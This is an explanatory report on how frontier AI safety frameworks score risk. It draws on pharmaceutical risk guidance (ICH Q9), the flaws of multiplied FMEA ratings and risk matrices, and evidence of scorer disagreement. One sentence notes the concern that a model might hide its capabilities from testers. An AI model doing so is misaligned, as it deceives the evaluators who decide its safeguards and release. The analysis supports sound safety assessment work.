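# Reducing subjectivity and scoring artifacts in the risk assessments of frontier AI safety frameworks

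## What is a risk score, and where do AI safety frameworks rely on one?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of them concentrate on a few dangers, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can act or do AI research on their own. Usually, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it, or hold it back.

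Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Seoul promises were voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Companies also keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework that August after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capability (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

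Somebody has to judge whether a model is capable enough, or a harm likely and severe enough, to trigger these rules. Drug manufacturers make similar judgements about their products, and since 2005 they have had an international guideline for doing so, ICH Q9. (ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which medicines regulators and the industry agree on technical standards.) ICH revised the guideline in 2023, partly because the risk scores depended too much on who did the scoring.

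### The parts of a risk

The European Medicines Agency's revised *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) bases a risk assessment on three questions: what might go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. For example, a crack in a glass vial is a hazard, and the infection a patient gets from the contaminated contents is the harm. For an AI model, the hazard might be an ability to coach a novice through growing a pathogen, and the harm would be the resulting deaths. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs, severity is how bad it would be, and risk is the combination of the two.

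Detectability is how easily someone can discover a hazard before it causes harm. Some scoring methods rate it separately, although it isn't part of the definition of risk. The guideline also treats detection as one way to lower the probability of harm, because an inspector who finds a cracked vial can throw it away before it reaches a patient. Residual risk, a term the guideline uses without defining, is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

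AI risk assessment can use this vocabulary with little change. The guideline takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) does the same, but counts economic damage as a harm alongside deaths and injuries. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two definitions and gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI because it focuses the assessment on harm to people.

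### What a number on a scale can bear

A risk score is a number or label that stands for the size of a risk, so that people can rank it against other risks or compare it with a limit. The kind of scale the numbers come from determines whether the arithmetic behind a score makes sense. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four kinds of scale in a 1946 article in *Science*. The examples and averages below come from a later version of his classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces.

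| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers support | Suitable average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on players' shirts | Telling same from different, and counting | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Also putting things in order | Median |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Also adding and subtracting distances | Arithmetic mean |
| Ratio | Length | Also multiplying, dividing and saying "twice as much" | Also the geometric mean |

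The last two rows differ in what zero means. Zero centimetres means no length, so 20 cm is twice as long as 10 cm. Zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

Most ratings of likelihood and severity are ordinal, which means they only give an order. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, a harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but it might be a little worse or a thousand times worse. Probabilities and death counts are on ratio scales, so multiplying a 10% chance by 1,000 deaths gives a meaningful result, 100 expected deaths. If a team multiplies a likelihood rating of 2 by a severity rating of 4, the score of 8 has no unit and isn't an amount of expected harm.

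Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scheme as a guide for statistical software and argue that it doesn't account for decades of progress in data analysis. This is a fair criticism of choosing statistical methods by rote, but it doesn't justify treating a severity of 4 as twice a severity of 2.

### How ratings become a score or a colour

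Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a method in which a team lists the ways a process can fail and rates each one. Suppose a team is examining a line that fills vials with an injectable drug, and it rates everything from 1 to 10. A badly seated stopper could let bacteria in, so severity gets a 9. It seldom happens, so occurrence gets a 3. The camera at the end of the line catches most cases, so detection gets a 4. (The detection scale runs backwards, with 10 for a fault that the checks would almost certainly miss.) The risk priority number, or RPN, is the product:

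9 × 3 × 4 = 108

A smudged label might get 3 × 6 × 2 = 36, so the team ranks the stopper above the label. If the team also has a cut-off of, say, 100, it must fix the stopper but may leave the label as it is. The guideline uses the name FMECA, where the C stands for criticality, only for the version that produces scores. It describes the output as a relative score for ranking failures against one another, which is a more limited use than deciding which failures are acceptable.

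To use a risk matrix, the assessor picks a row for likelihood and a column for severity and reads off a colour, with no multiplication. Here is a small invented matrix, with likelihood per year.

| | Minor (under 10 deaths) | Serious (10 to 999) | Severe (1,000 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely (over 20%)** | Amber | Red | Red |
| **Possible (2% to 20%)** | Green | Amber | Red |
| **Unlikely (under 2%)** | Green | Green | Amber |

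An accident that would kill 50 people and has a 5% chance of happening each year counts as "possible" and "serious", so it is rated amber. Koessler and colleagues call this kind of scale semi-quantitative because each category covers a range of numbers. The categories in a qualitative matrix are defined only in words.

### Two different ways for a score to go wrong

An assessor who puts the yearly chance of that accident at 1% gets green from this grid. A colleague who reads the same evidence and says 5% gets amber. Nothing about the hazard differs between them. This is subjectivity: variation in an assessment that comes from who made it and how they see the risk. (If the colleague had seen an extra set of test results, the gap would be a difference in evidence, and a perfectly healthy one.)

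Now suppose everyone agrees on every input. One hazard has a 19% chance of killing 900 people, and another has a 3% chance of killing 1,000. The grid colours the first amber and the second red, even though the first carries 171 expected deaths and the second 30. The category boundaries put the two risks in the wrong order, without any mistake or bias from the assessors. This is a scoring artifact, a feature of the result that comes from the scale or the arithmetic and not from the risk.

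The guideline doesn't separate these two faults. It lists "poorly designed risk scoring scales" among the sources of subjectivity, next to bias and badly defined risk questions. That is right for some scales. If a form offers the word "likely" without a number, people will interpret it differently, and a written definition will bring their answers closer together. But the grid above has numerical boundaries throughout and still ranks the two hazards in the wrong order, so training assessors to agree perfectly wouldn't correct the ranking. Replacing the grid with plain probabilities would remove the boundaries, but one person would still say 1% and the other 5%.

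Agreement between evaluators is therefore a limited test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. A framework that fails this test has a problem with subjectivity, but one that passes may still produce many scoring artifacts.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

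A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. Other industries state theirs in numbers, and Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

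A capability threshold describes something a model can do. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. This threshold identifies what might go wrong but gives no probability or count of victims, so it leaves the other two of the three questions mostly to the reader.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks. These thresholds stand in for risk, but Koessler and colleagues call them an imperfect proxy because the danger also depends on how many malicious people can access the model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well prepared society is. For example, the same model poses a different risk behind a monitored service than as a free download. The labels can also obscure the difference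 between capability and risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its limits "risk thresholds" but defined them by capability.

Developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds because they can test what a model does, but nobody can yet estimate the resulting risk with much confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defends capability thresholds on these grounds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation can set its limits using failure data and well-understood failure modes, but AI has no comparable history. Koessler and colleagues mostly agree, and add that a numerical risk limit gives a company a motive to produce low estimates. They still want companies to set risk thresholds first, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set capability thresholds accordingly. Otherwise,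 a company can't know whether its thresholds for, say, cyberattacks and bioweapons allow the same amount of risk, and it can decide what is acceptable after seeing the results.

The evidence suggests that most companies had skipped this step, at least on paper. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The limits often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages also rest on judgement, but the general finding looks safe because all twelve companies scored so low. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise described risk thresholds as "often implicit", meaning that they have to be inferred from what a developer does about a model. By July 2026 five major developers had issued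 new or fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

AI frameworks rely on risk scores, though they seldom use that name. Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical, a four-step ordinal scale. Some developers include a basic risk matrix, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark results, which look like more precise measures of risk than they are. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that answers 40%. When a model crosses a threshold, somebody must still judge whether the safeguards have brought the residual risk low enough.

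### Why compare AI with medicines

Researchers in this field often borrow from older industries. Ziosi and colleagues list proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, and others that compare AI practice with standards in healthcare. For scoring, drug manufacturing is a useful model because its guideline can be used without good failure data. It allows "informed opinions" as an input alongside historical records, and it includes a method, preliminary hazard analysis, for use early in a project when little is known about the design. Consequential decisions then rest on the opinions of a team of experts. Those experts may have their own interests, since the guideline's list of suitable members includes business development, sales and marketing staff as well as statisticians and clinicians.

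The match is far from complete. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible, and a model might hide its capabilities from testers. Outside checks also differ. Under the guideline, medicines inspectors can consider how robust a company's risk management is when deciding how often to visit. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases the model.

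## Why did medicines regulators conclude that risk assessments were too subjective?

When ICH published Q9 in 2005, few drug manufacturers formally assessed risk. ICH asked them to judge each risk on scientific knowledge, with the patient in mind, and to match their effort to the size of the risk. It also listed tools that other industries used, including FMEA, but didn't explain them in much detail. Companies that managed risk well could hope for lighter supervision.

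Regulators then wrote this advice into their rules, as O'Donnell and Kartoglu (2024) recount in *QRM, Knowledge Management, and the Importance of ICH Q9(R1)*. QRM, or quality risk management, is the industry's name for the whole activity. In 2008 the EU added Q9's principles to the first chapter of its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for running a drug factory. Later updates added them to almost every other part of the guide. Inspectors also took up the method. In 2012 PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates, published a scheme for planning inspections by risk, which the EU adopted.

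Companies now used risk assessments to decide how thoroughly to test a process before relying on it, and what to recheck after changing equipment. A low rating could mean less testing, so it mattered a good deal where the ratings came from.

### What inspectors found

Kevin O'Donnell, an inspector at Ireland's medicines regulator, the Health Products Regulatory Authority, led the revision of Q9. *Evolving Quality Risk Management* (2026), published in the trade magazine International Pharmaceutical Industry, summarizes a podcast in which he explained the reasons for it, speaking for himself. O'Donnell had seen assessments that contained very little data and leaned towards predetermined conclusions. Teams often arrived at their probabilities by brainstorming. He also warned that when managers like to see every entry in a risk register green, their staff learn not to report anything else.

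O'Donnell and Kartoglu give examples from inspections. Some companies rated a fault as easy to detect when they had nothing in place to detect it, or as unlikely when they had neither preventive measures nor data. Others rated suppliers as low risk despite recurring quality problems. In one kind of case, a company classed recurring defects in a starting material as minor even though it had rejected the affected lots for critical defects. In all these examples, teams gave reassuring ratings when the evidence was missing or contradicted them, which is different from a close judgment about whether the chance of an accident is 1% or 5%.

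An older example comes from O'Donnell's (2011) conference slides in *Commercial Manufacturing*. A company had recently validated its process for making a tablet, meaning it had tested the process and found it reliable. It then had to reject seven batches made between July and September 2010, some because they contained too little of the active ingredient. Nobody at the company reconsidered whether the validation still held.

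British inspectors have similar complaints. *Critical Deficiencies Undermine QRM Effectiveness* (O'Donnell, 2025) reports a conference panel at which Graham Carroll, of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), described companies that set risk levels by counting checks. They rated a risk medium if they had two ways of detecting a fault and low if they had three, though they often had little idea how well each check worked. Three independent checks that each catch 30% of faults still miss about a third of them, while a single check that catches 90% misses a tenth.

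Mulholland, an experienced auditor, writes in *Quality Risk Management* (Mulholland and Greene, 2020) that it isn't always clear how a team assigned its ranks or why it chose a particular tool. The MHRA has also had to address the suspicion that companies choose numbers that lower the total. According to *English Supervisory Authority MHRA Publishes Answers to FAQs on Risk Management*, the agency expects companies to justify their numbers, and its inspectors watch for misuse.

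All of this evidence is testimony from experienced people. It doesn't show what share of assessments were bad, and inspectors probably remember the bad ones best. The sources also aren't fully independent of each other. O'Donnell wrote or co-wrote much of this literature, often with researchers at what is now Technological University Dublin, where Mulholland and Greene also work. Carroll's account is more independent, and the inspectors' examples are specific enough to be hard to dismiss as one man's opinion. Together, these accounts make a good case that the problem was real.

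### Rating a fault before listing the controls

The most useful early explanation of this subjectivity came from *Quality Risk Management* (O'Donnell, Greene and colleagues, 2012), which observed that most versions of FMEA didn't require teams to formally consider their existing controls before rating a fault. A control is anything that prevents a fault, catches it or limits the damage. If nobody lists the controls first, one person may rate a loose vial stopper assuming that a camera will catch it, while another assumes there is no camera. They will give different scores without knowing why.

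O'Donnell and colleagues wanted teams to list every control first, judge how well it worked, and record which of the three ratings it affected. They illustrate this with a step in making a drug's active ingredient, where a solution must have a pH between 4.8 and 5.2 before an extraction begins. Only two of the seven controls in their example prevent the fault, and most of the others detect it. A team seeing this list might decide that it relied too much on detecting faults.

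People had the most trouble with severity. Participants in O'Donnell's workshops often assumed that the severity of a fault was fixed, but some controls reduce it. For example, if a manufacturer approves a second supplier of an ingredient, patients are less likely to go without their medicine when the first supplier fails. The first supplier is no less likely to fail, and the failure is no easier to notice.

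A control can also work much less well than its name suggests. O'Donnell and colleagues cite a court case in which, in 1949, Bristol Laboratories challenged a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigator's findings about particle contamination. The dispute led to a blind test with 150 ampoules of sterile saline, 38 of which the investigator had rejected. An expert witness for the FDA reinspected the ampoules and passed 36 of those 38.

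The case is about visual inspection, not risk scores, and it doesn't show which of the two inspectors was right. But it is relevant to detection ratings, since a team that gives a fault a good detection rating because somebody looks at every vial assumes that visual inspection works. O'Donnell and colleagues also cite an estimate that visual inspection may be only 79% effective in some cases, which would let 21 out of every 100 faulty vials through.

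The regulators objected that companies used a cut-off on the RPN to decide which risks to reduce, often without a clear reason for the number they had chosen. At the 2025 panel, Kevin O'Donnell asked how different a score of 58 really was from a 62 when the cut-off was 60, since in many companies only the 62 required action. Carroll added that most risks below a cut-off are left as they are. The regulators also doubted that multiplying the three ratings was mathematically valid.

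A cut-off also gives the team a score to aim for. The loose stopper scored 108 against a cut-off of 100. If the team lowers the occurrence rating from 3 to 2, the score falls to 72 and nobody has to fix the machine. If the 3 was a guess, the team can easily make this change without being dishonest.

### How bias enters a scoring meeting

According to O'Donnell's 2026 account, companies paid little attention to anchoring, confirmation bias and groupthink. These errors of judgement, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, could affect a meeting about the stopper.

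Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. If the chair opens by reading out last year's occurrence rating of 2, an engineer who would have written 5 if asked alone might propose a 3, and the discussion might settle between 2 and 3. A 2 gives the score of 72 again and a 5 would give 180, so the chair's opening remark could decide whether the stopper's score falls above or below the cut-off.

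Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, and giving it more weight. It can affect an assessment before the meeting starts, when somebody chooses which records to bring. A production team that believes its line is sound might collect the reports on clean batches and blame two complaints about leaking vials on rough handling by the courier. This would explain some of the conclusions that O'Donnell thought were fixed in advance. In other cases, the company probably just wanted to make a change and needed paperwork to support it.

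Groupthink occurs when members of a group keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement. For example, a technician who adjusts a stoppering machine every week might say nothing when the production manager calls the fault rare. ICH's *Subjectivity in Quality Risk Management*, the training slides for the revised guideline, warns about the influence of "loud or senior people" for this reason.

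Such a meeting may end with everyone agreeing on a score of 2, and the worksheet then looks as solid as it would if they had each reached that number separately. Another team, with a different chair, might agree just as firmly on a 5. Checking whether the members of one team agree does not reveal this subjectivity.

Open disagreement can also disappear from the record. O'Donnell's 2011 slides describe a team that couldn't agree on the probability of a fault and recorded an average, which left the risk estimate in doubt until later experiments gave a better figure. If half the team says 2 and the other half says 8, the worksheet will show a 5 that nobody believes. Recording both numbers and the reason for the dispute would be more useful, because the company could then see which experiment to run.

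It is harder to say how often any of this happens in drug companies, because O'Donnell and his colleagues mostly infer the biases from poor assessments and from research in psychology. The inference is reasonable, but a poor rating can also come from ignorance or haste.

### The diagnosis of 2020

ICH agreed to revise the guideline in November 2019. It explained why a year later in a concept paper, which Pluta (2020) summarises in *ICH Q9 (R1) Quality Risk Management Revision*. The guideline had not delivered all the benefits ICH expected in 2005, and ICH listed four problems, with high levels of subjectivity first. The others were risks to the supply of medicines, confusion about formality (how much structure, documentation and rigour an assessment needs) and a lack of clarity about how to base decisions on risk.

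In a passage quoted in *Shining a Light on the Long Shadow of Subjectivity in Quality Risk Management* (Ziaie, Greene and Lipa, 2024), ICH attributed subjectivity to highly subjective scoring methods and to differences in how people perceive hazards, risks and harms. It accepted that companies could never remove subjectivity completely, but thought they could control it with known methods, including ones that address bias.

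ICH also predicted that less subjective assessments "should lead to fewer quality defects", and so to fewer recalls and shortages. The business plan for the revision stated more tentatively that better risk management "may result in fewer quality defects and recalls" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2022, *ICH releases revised Q9 guideline to improve risk assessments*).

However, Ziaie and colleagues found no definition of subjectivity in ICH's 2005 guideline, concept paper or final revision, and they worry that companies will interpret the word in different ways. For example, a company that takes it to mean only personal bias might retrain its staff but keep a badly designed scale.

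### The nitrosamine impurities

The best-known failure behind the revision, the contamination of medicines with nitrosamines, had little to do with scores. From June 2018, regulators received reports of these impurities in several medicines, including valsartan and other "sartans", which treat high blood pressure. *Nitrosamines*, a notice from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), describes the impurities as probable human carcinogens, although most sartans contained none or very little.

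The impurities came partly from the materials and reaction steps that manufacturers chose for making the active ingredients (Spinei, 2019, *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*). Pharmaceutical Technology's *Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicinal Products* also describes contamination in products packed in nitrocellulose blisters, and a risk from solvents and reagents containing amine impurities, which can react to form nitrosamines. The EU investigators looking for the cause of the sartan impurities had concentrated on amines that form when other chemicals break down, and overlooked those already in the solvent.

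O'Donnell treats the episode as a failure to identify hazards and to learn across the industry. The episode prompted the Irish regulator to begin the talks with the EMA that led to the revision. In an FMEA, a team rates only the faults it has written down. If nobody writes "this reaction could form a nitrosamine", even an unbiased team with a perfect scale would not rate that risk.

Missing a hazard could also be called a problem of subjectivity, because choosing which hazards to list is a judgement. ICH says that subjectivity can affect the identification of hazards, and a team that is sure its process is clean will probably search less hard. But missing hazards require a different remedy from subjective ratings. Manufacturers needed chemists to ask what else their reactions might produce, and they needed to hear about problems at other companies. AI developers have the same weakness wherever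 their frameworks cover only a short list of dangers, because better ratings for cyberattacks and bioweapons won't reveal a danger that isn't on the list.

### Did subjective scores cause the defects?

ICH's prediction assumes that subjective assessments were letting defects through. The usual figure cited is from Ireland, where quality defects reported to the regulator rose more than tenfold between 2002 and 2021, according to Ziaie and colleagues, who drew on a talk by O'Donnell. O'Donnell and Kartoglu later put the rise since 2002 at eightfold.

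Neither figure is strong evidence about risk scores. O'Donnell and Kartoglu acknowledge that companies became more willing to report defects over the period and that products and supply chains grew more complex. Recalls only doubled, so if reports rose eightfold, recalls per report fell to about a quarter of their earlier level, as one would expect if many of the extra reports concerned lesser problems. The figures also don't account for how many medicines were on the market, and the count starts in 2002, three years before Q9 existed.

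Some of the defects were serious. In June 2023 a company recalled 30 mg capsules of lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, because at least one pack contained 70 mg capsules. Earlier that year, levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, was recalled because it might have been ten times too strong. These medicines came from licensed factories that were supposed to have used risk assessments to validate their processes. O'Donnell and Kartoglu ask whether the companies had missed the hazards, whether they had failed to connect their risk assessments to their testing, or whether something else was to blame, but they don't settle the question. The wrong capsules could as easily have ended up in a pack because of a careless changeover between products as because of a bad risk score.

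The closest thing to a direct link is a 2012 company study that came up at the 2025 panel. It found that about 28% of the serious deviations from the approved process at one site stemmed from changes that the company had assessed and carried out poorly. This connects weak assessment with real failures, but the study covers only one site and doesn't separate bad assessment from bad execution or isolate the effect of scoring.

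*Managing risk to the patient* (Waldron, 2017), a doctoral thesis that used a survey, interviews and pilot case studies, concluded that after twelve years of quality risk management, patients were no better protected than before the industry adopted it. Waldron attributes this to immature practice in general, which could include subjective scoring but also companies that filled in the forms and then ignored them.

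No study isolates subjective scoring as a cause of defects. That would require comparing defect counts at similar factories that scored their risks in different ways. ICH's prediction therefore remains plausible but unproven. The case for the revision doesn't depend on that prediction. If changing who chairs the assessment can move a fault across a cut-off, the score is a poor guide to which faults a company should fix, even in a factory that has never had a recall.

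## What goes wrong when risk ratings are multiplied?

The regulators doubted that companies could validly multiply three ratings into a risk priority number. An example with two ratings shows why. Suppose a team rates severity and likelihood as low, medium or high, and numbers these levels 1, 2 and 3. One risk has high severity and low likelihood, so it scores 3 × 1 = 3. Another is medium on both and scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the team ranks it first.

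Now suppose the team labels the same three levels 1, 2 and 5, without changing its judgment of either risk. The first risk now scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the second still scores 4, so their order reverses. Both sets of labels are legitimate, because the numbers on an ordinal scale indicate only the order of the levels. Some practitioners use 1, 3 and 9, which makes the two risks tie at 9.

If one fault is both worse and more likely than another, the product of its ratings will be larger whatever increasing labels the team chooses for the two scales. If it is worse but less likely, which fault ranks first can depend on the labels. This second case is where a team needs help, since the ranking in the first is obvious without a formula. The problem arises wherever people multiply ordinal ratings, including in NVIDIA's framework for its AI models.

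The statistician Donald Wheeler calls RPNs "utter and complete nonsense" for this reason. When he made the argument in a trade magazine article, *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011), one reader replied that all measurement starts with an arbitrary agreement, such as how long an inch is. But converting inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54, so a table that was twice as long as another still is. Changing a rating of 3 to a 5 while leaving the 1 and the 2 alone changes its ratio to both of them.

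Multiplying actual probabilities by amounts of harm makes sense, but ratings aren't proportional to either. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) reproduces a rating table for car factories in which an occurrence rating of 5 means a probability of about 0.05% and a 10 means about 10%, so doubling the rating from 5 to 10 multiplies the probability by about 200. The steps are also uneven, since going from 9 to 10 doubles the probability while going from 3 to 4 multiplies it by ten.

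One way to avoid this problem is to use estimated probabilities directly. Barends, Oldenhof and colleagues, in *Risk analysis of analytical validations by probabilistic modification of FMEA*, proposed a probabilistic version of FMEA for checking laboratory tests. But most FMEA teams still use ratings from 1 to 10, and multiplying them produces some odd scores.

### Most of the scores cannot occur

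*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2005) lists the main faults of the risk priority number (RPN), and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains them with examples. An RPN is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products between 1 and 1,000, so 88% of the scale is empty. For example, no multiple of 11 or 13 can occur, because neither number divides any rating from 1 to 10.

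The gaps between possible scores are widest at the top of the scale, where the six highest scores are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. The top four cover a fifth of the whole scale, while the bottom four (1, 2, 3 and 4) cover less than half a percent of it. A difference of 100 points is therefore hard to interpret, because no score lies between 900 and 1,000, but the same difference lower down spans dozens of possible scores.

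This also makes it easy to misjudge how high a score is. Wheeler found that 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings score less than 360, even though 360 is only just over a third of the maximum score of 1,000. Similarly, a cut-off of 100 is only a tenth of the maximum, but it would have let through nearly half of the 10,000 sets of ratings that Barsalou (2022) simulated in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*.

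Since the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, very different faults often tie. The scores 60, 72 and 120 each come from 24 combinations. Wheeler gives the example of two car faults that both score 360 under the motor industry's old manual. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, though the designers have a fairly good chance of catching it before production (10 × 9 × 4). The other is a flaw in fit and finish that is equally common and that they can't detect at the design stage (4 × 9 × 10).

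A shorter scale doesn't help much. One of Wheeler's clients switched to four levels, numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9, but the 64 possible combinations still produce only 16 different scores.

### How much one point is worth

When three ratings are multiplied, raising one by a point increases the score by the product of the other two. Shebl and colleagues compare two faults that both score 192, one rated 3 × 8 × 8 and the other 8 × 3 × 8, where the first number is severity. One more point of severity raises the first score by 64, to 256, and the second by 24, to 216. A single point adds only 1 to the score if the other two ratings are both 1, but adds 100 if they are both 10.

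Changing the lowest rating by one point changes the product by the largest percentage. The loose vial stopper scored 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 for severity, occurrence and detection, and lowering occurrence by one point reduced the score to 72. Lowering severity by one point would reduce it only to 96, and lowering detection by one point would reduce it to 81, though either change would also bring it below a cut-off of 100. For a serious fault that seldom happens, the occurrence rating is also likely to be based on the least data.

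Multiplication also allows easy detection to offset high severity. Suppose a filling line sometimes puts the wrong drug in a vial. The team rates this 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 1 for detection, because a scanner checks every vial, so the score is 40. A scuffed carton that nobody checks for might score 2 × 5 × 8 = 80. If the scanner's rating is accurate, putting the carton first may be defensible. But if the rating should be 5, the wrong drug should score 200, and the team has ranked a potentially fatal mix-up below a cosmetic flaw because it overestimated the scanner.

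Many organisations add a rule to prevent this. TG-100, the American guidance for medical physicists, selects the quarter of faults with the highest RPNs and also any fault with a severity of 8 or more. One of Wheeler's readers first sorts faults into three severity classes and uses the RPN only within each class. These rules are sensible, but they override the product where it matters most.

Wheeler instead proposes writing the three ratings side by side as a code. A fault rated 4 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection becomes 425, and the team works down from the highest code. Relabelling the levels can't change this order, because it doesn't depend on the distances between them. However, a one-step difference in severity outweighs any difference in the other two ratings. Another reader objected that, on a longer scale, an 811 would come before a 799, although the 799 is almost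 as severe, far more common and nearly impossible to detect.

### Scores on either side of a cut-off

These faults matter most when a company uses the score to decide which risks it can leave alone. Kevin O'Donnell, who had questioned the difference between a 58 and a 62 at the 2025 panel, used a similar example in the podcast that International Pharmaceutical Industry summarised, with scores of 48 and 52 around a limit of 50. The difference has no mathematical meaning, he explained, when both numbers come from subjective ordinal ratings. (In fact a 52 is one of the impossible scores, because it is a multiple of 13. The nearest possible score above 50 is 54.)

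A fault that scores below the limit can easily be worse than one that scores above it. If a hairline crack in a vial scores 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 and a smudged label scores 3 × 6 × 3 = 54, the company has to fix the label but can leave the crack. Lowering the limit to 45 would mean the crack has to be fixed too, but some other pair of faults would then have the same problem.

O'Donnell, giving a personal view and not ICH's official advice on RPNs, would drop strict cut-offs and use the scores to set relative priorities and look for clusters of risks. He would also put more effort into checking whether the controls work. Barsalou likewise says an FMEA should never have a threshold, though some customers in the car industry insist on one.

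Cut-offs remain common. In 2026, *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* described action as conventionally mandatory for scores above 125. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* used a cut-off of 100, partly to keep the number of faults for detailed review manageable. Limiting the number of reviews is a reasonable way to plan a team's workload, but it is unrelated to how much risk a patient should bear.

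### Do separate teams get the same scores?

The best-known test of whether two teams would produce the same ratings comes from a doctoral thesis by Nada Shebl, a pharmacy researcher in London. For *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010), Shebl recruited 14 healthcare professionals at two hospitals in the same NHS trust and split them into two teams of seven based on when they could attend. Each team had at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Both teams analysed how the hospitals used vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong.

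Shebl tried to keep everything else the same. The teams had the same leader and facilitator, who stayed out of the discussion, and the same start and end points for the process. Each team held four 90-minute meetings and set its ratings by consensus on scales from 1 to 10.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Range of RPNs | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 |
| Sum of all RPNs | 3,589 | 11,585 |
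| Failures scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 |
| Failures scoring 200 or more | 0 | More than 20 |

The teams drew similar maps of the process, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and none of the 17 had the same RPN. For example, giving a dose at the wrong time scored 100 with one team and 576 with the other. Not having a drip line in place scored 16 and 240. No failure was in both teams' top five.

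Some of this has little to do with multiplication. Two-thirds of each team's failures were missing from the other team's list, and changing the arithmetic would not add them. The makeup of the teams probably mattered, since the second had four pharmacists and the first had a laboratory manager. But multiplication does widen the gap when one team is generally more cautious than the other. A team that rates a fault 4 on all three scales gets 64, and a team that rates it 6 on all three gets 216. When Shebl left detection out of the product, the second team's total fell from about 3.2 times the first team's to 1.7 times.

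A relative rule is less affected by this difference in caution than a fixed cut-off. If each team had acted on failures that scored above its own average, the first would have tackled 26 and the second 24, though the two sets would still have been largely different.

Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 matched a failure that the teams had listed, and seven of the other nine involved missed doses, which neither team had thought of. The teams' likelihood ratings bore little relation to how often staff reported each problem. However, the set of incidents is small, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong, so the comparison can't show which team's scores were more accurate.

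A later study avoided the problem of different lists. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021), 13 professionals from two American cancer centres drew up a single list of 87 possible failures, which each centre then rated separately. Both centres used the same model of machine to irradiate a patient's whole body. Their top 20 lists had six failures in common, barely more than the four to five that two random lists of 20 would share on average.

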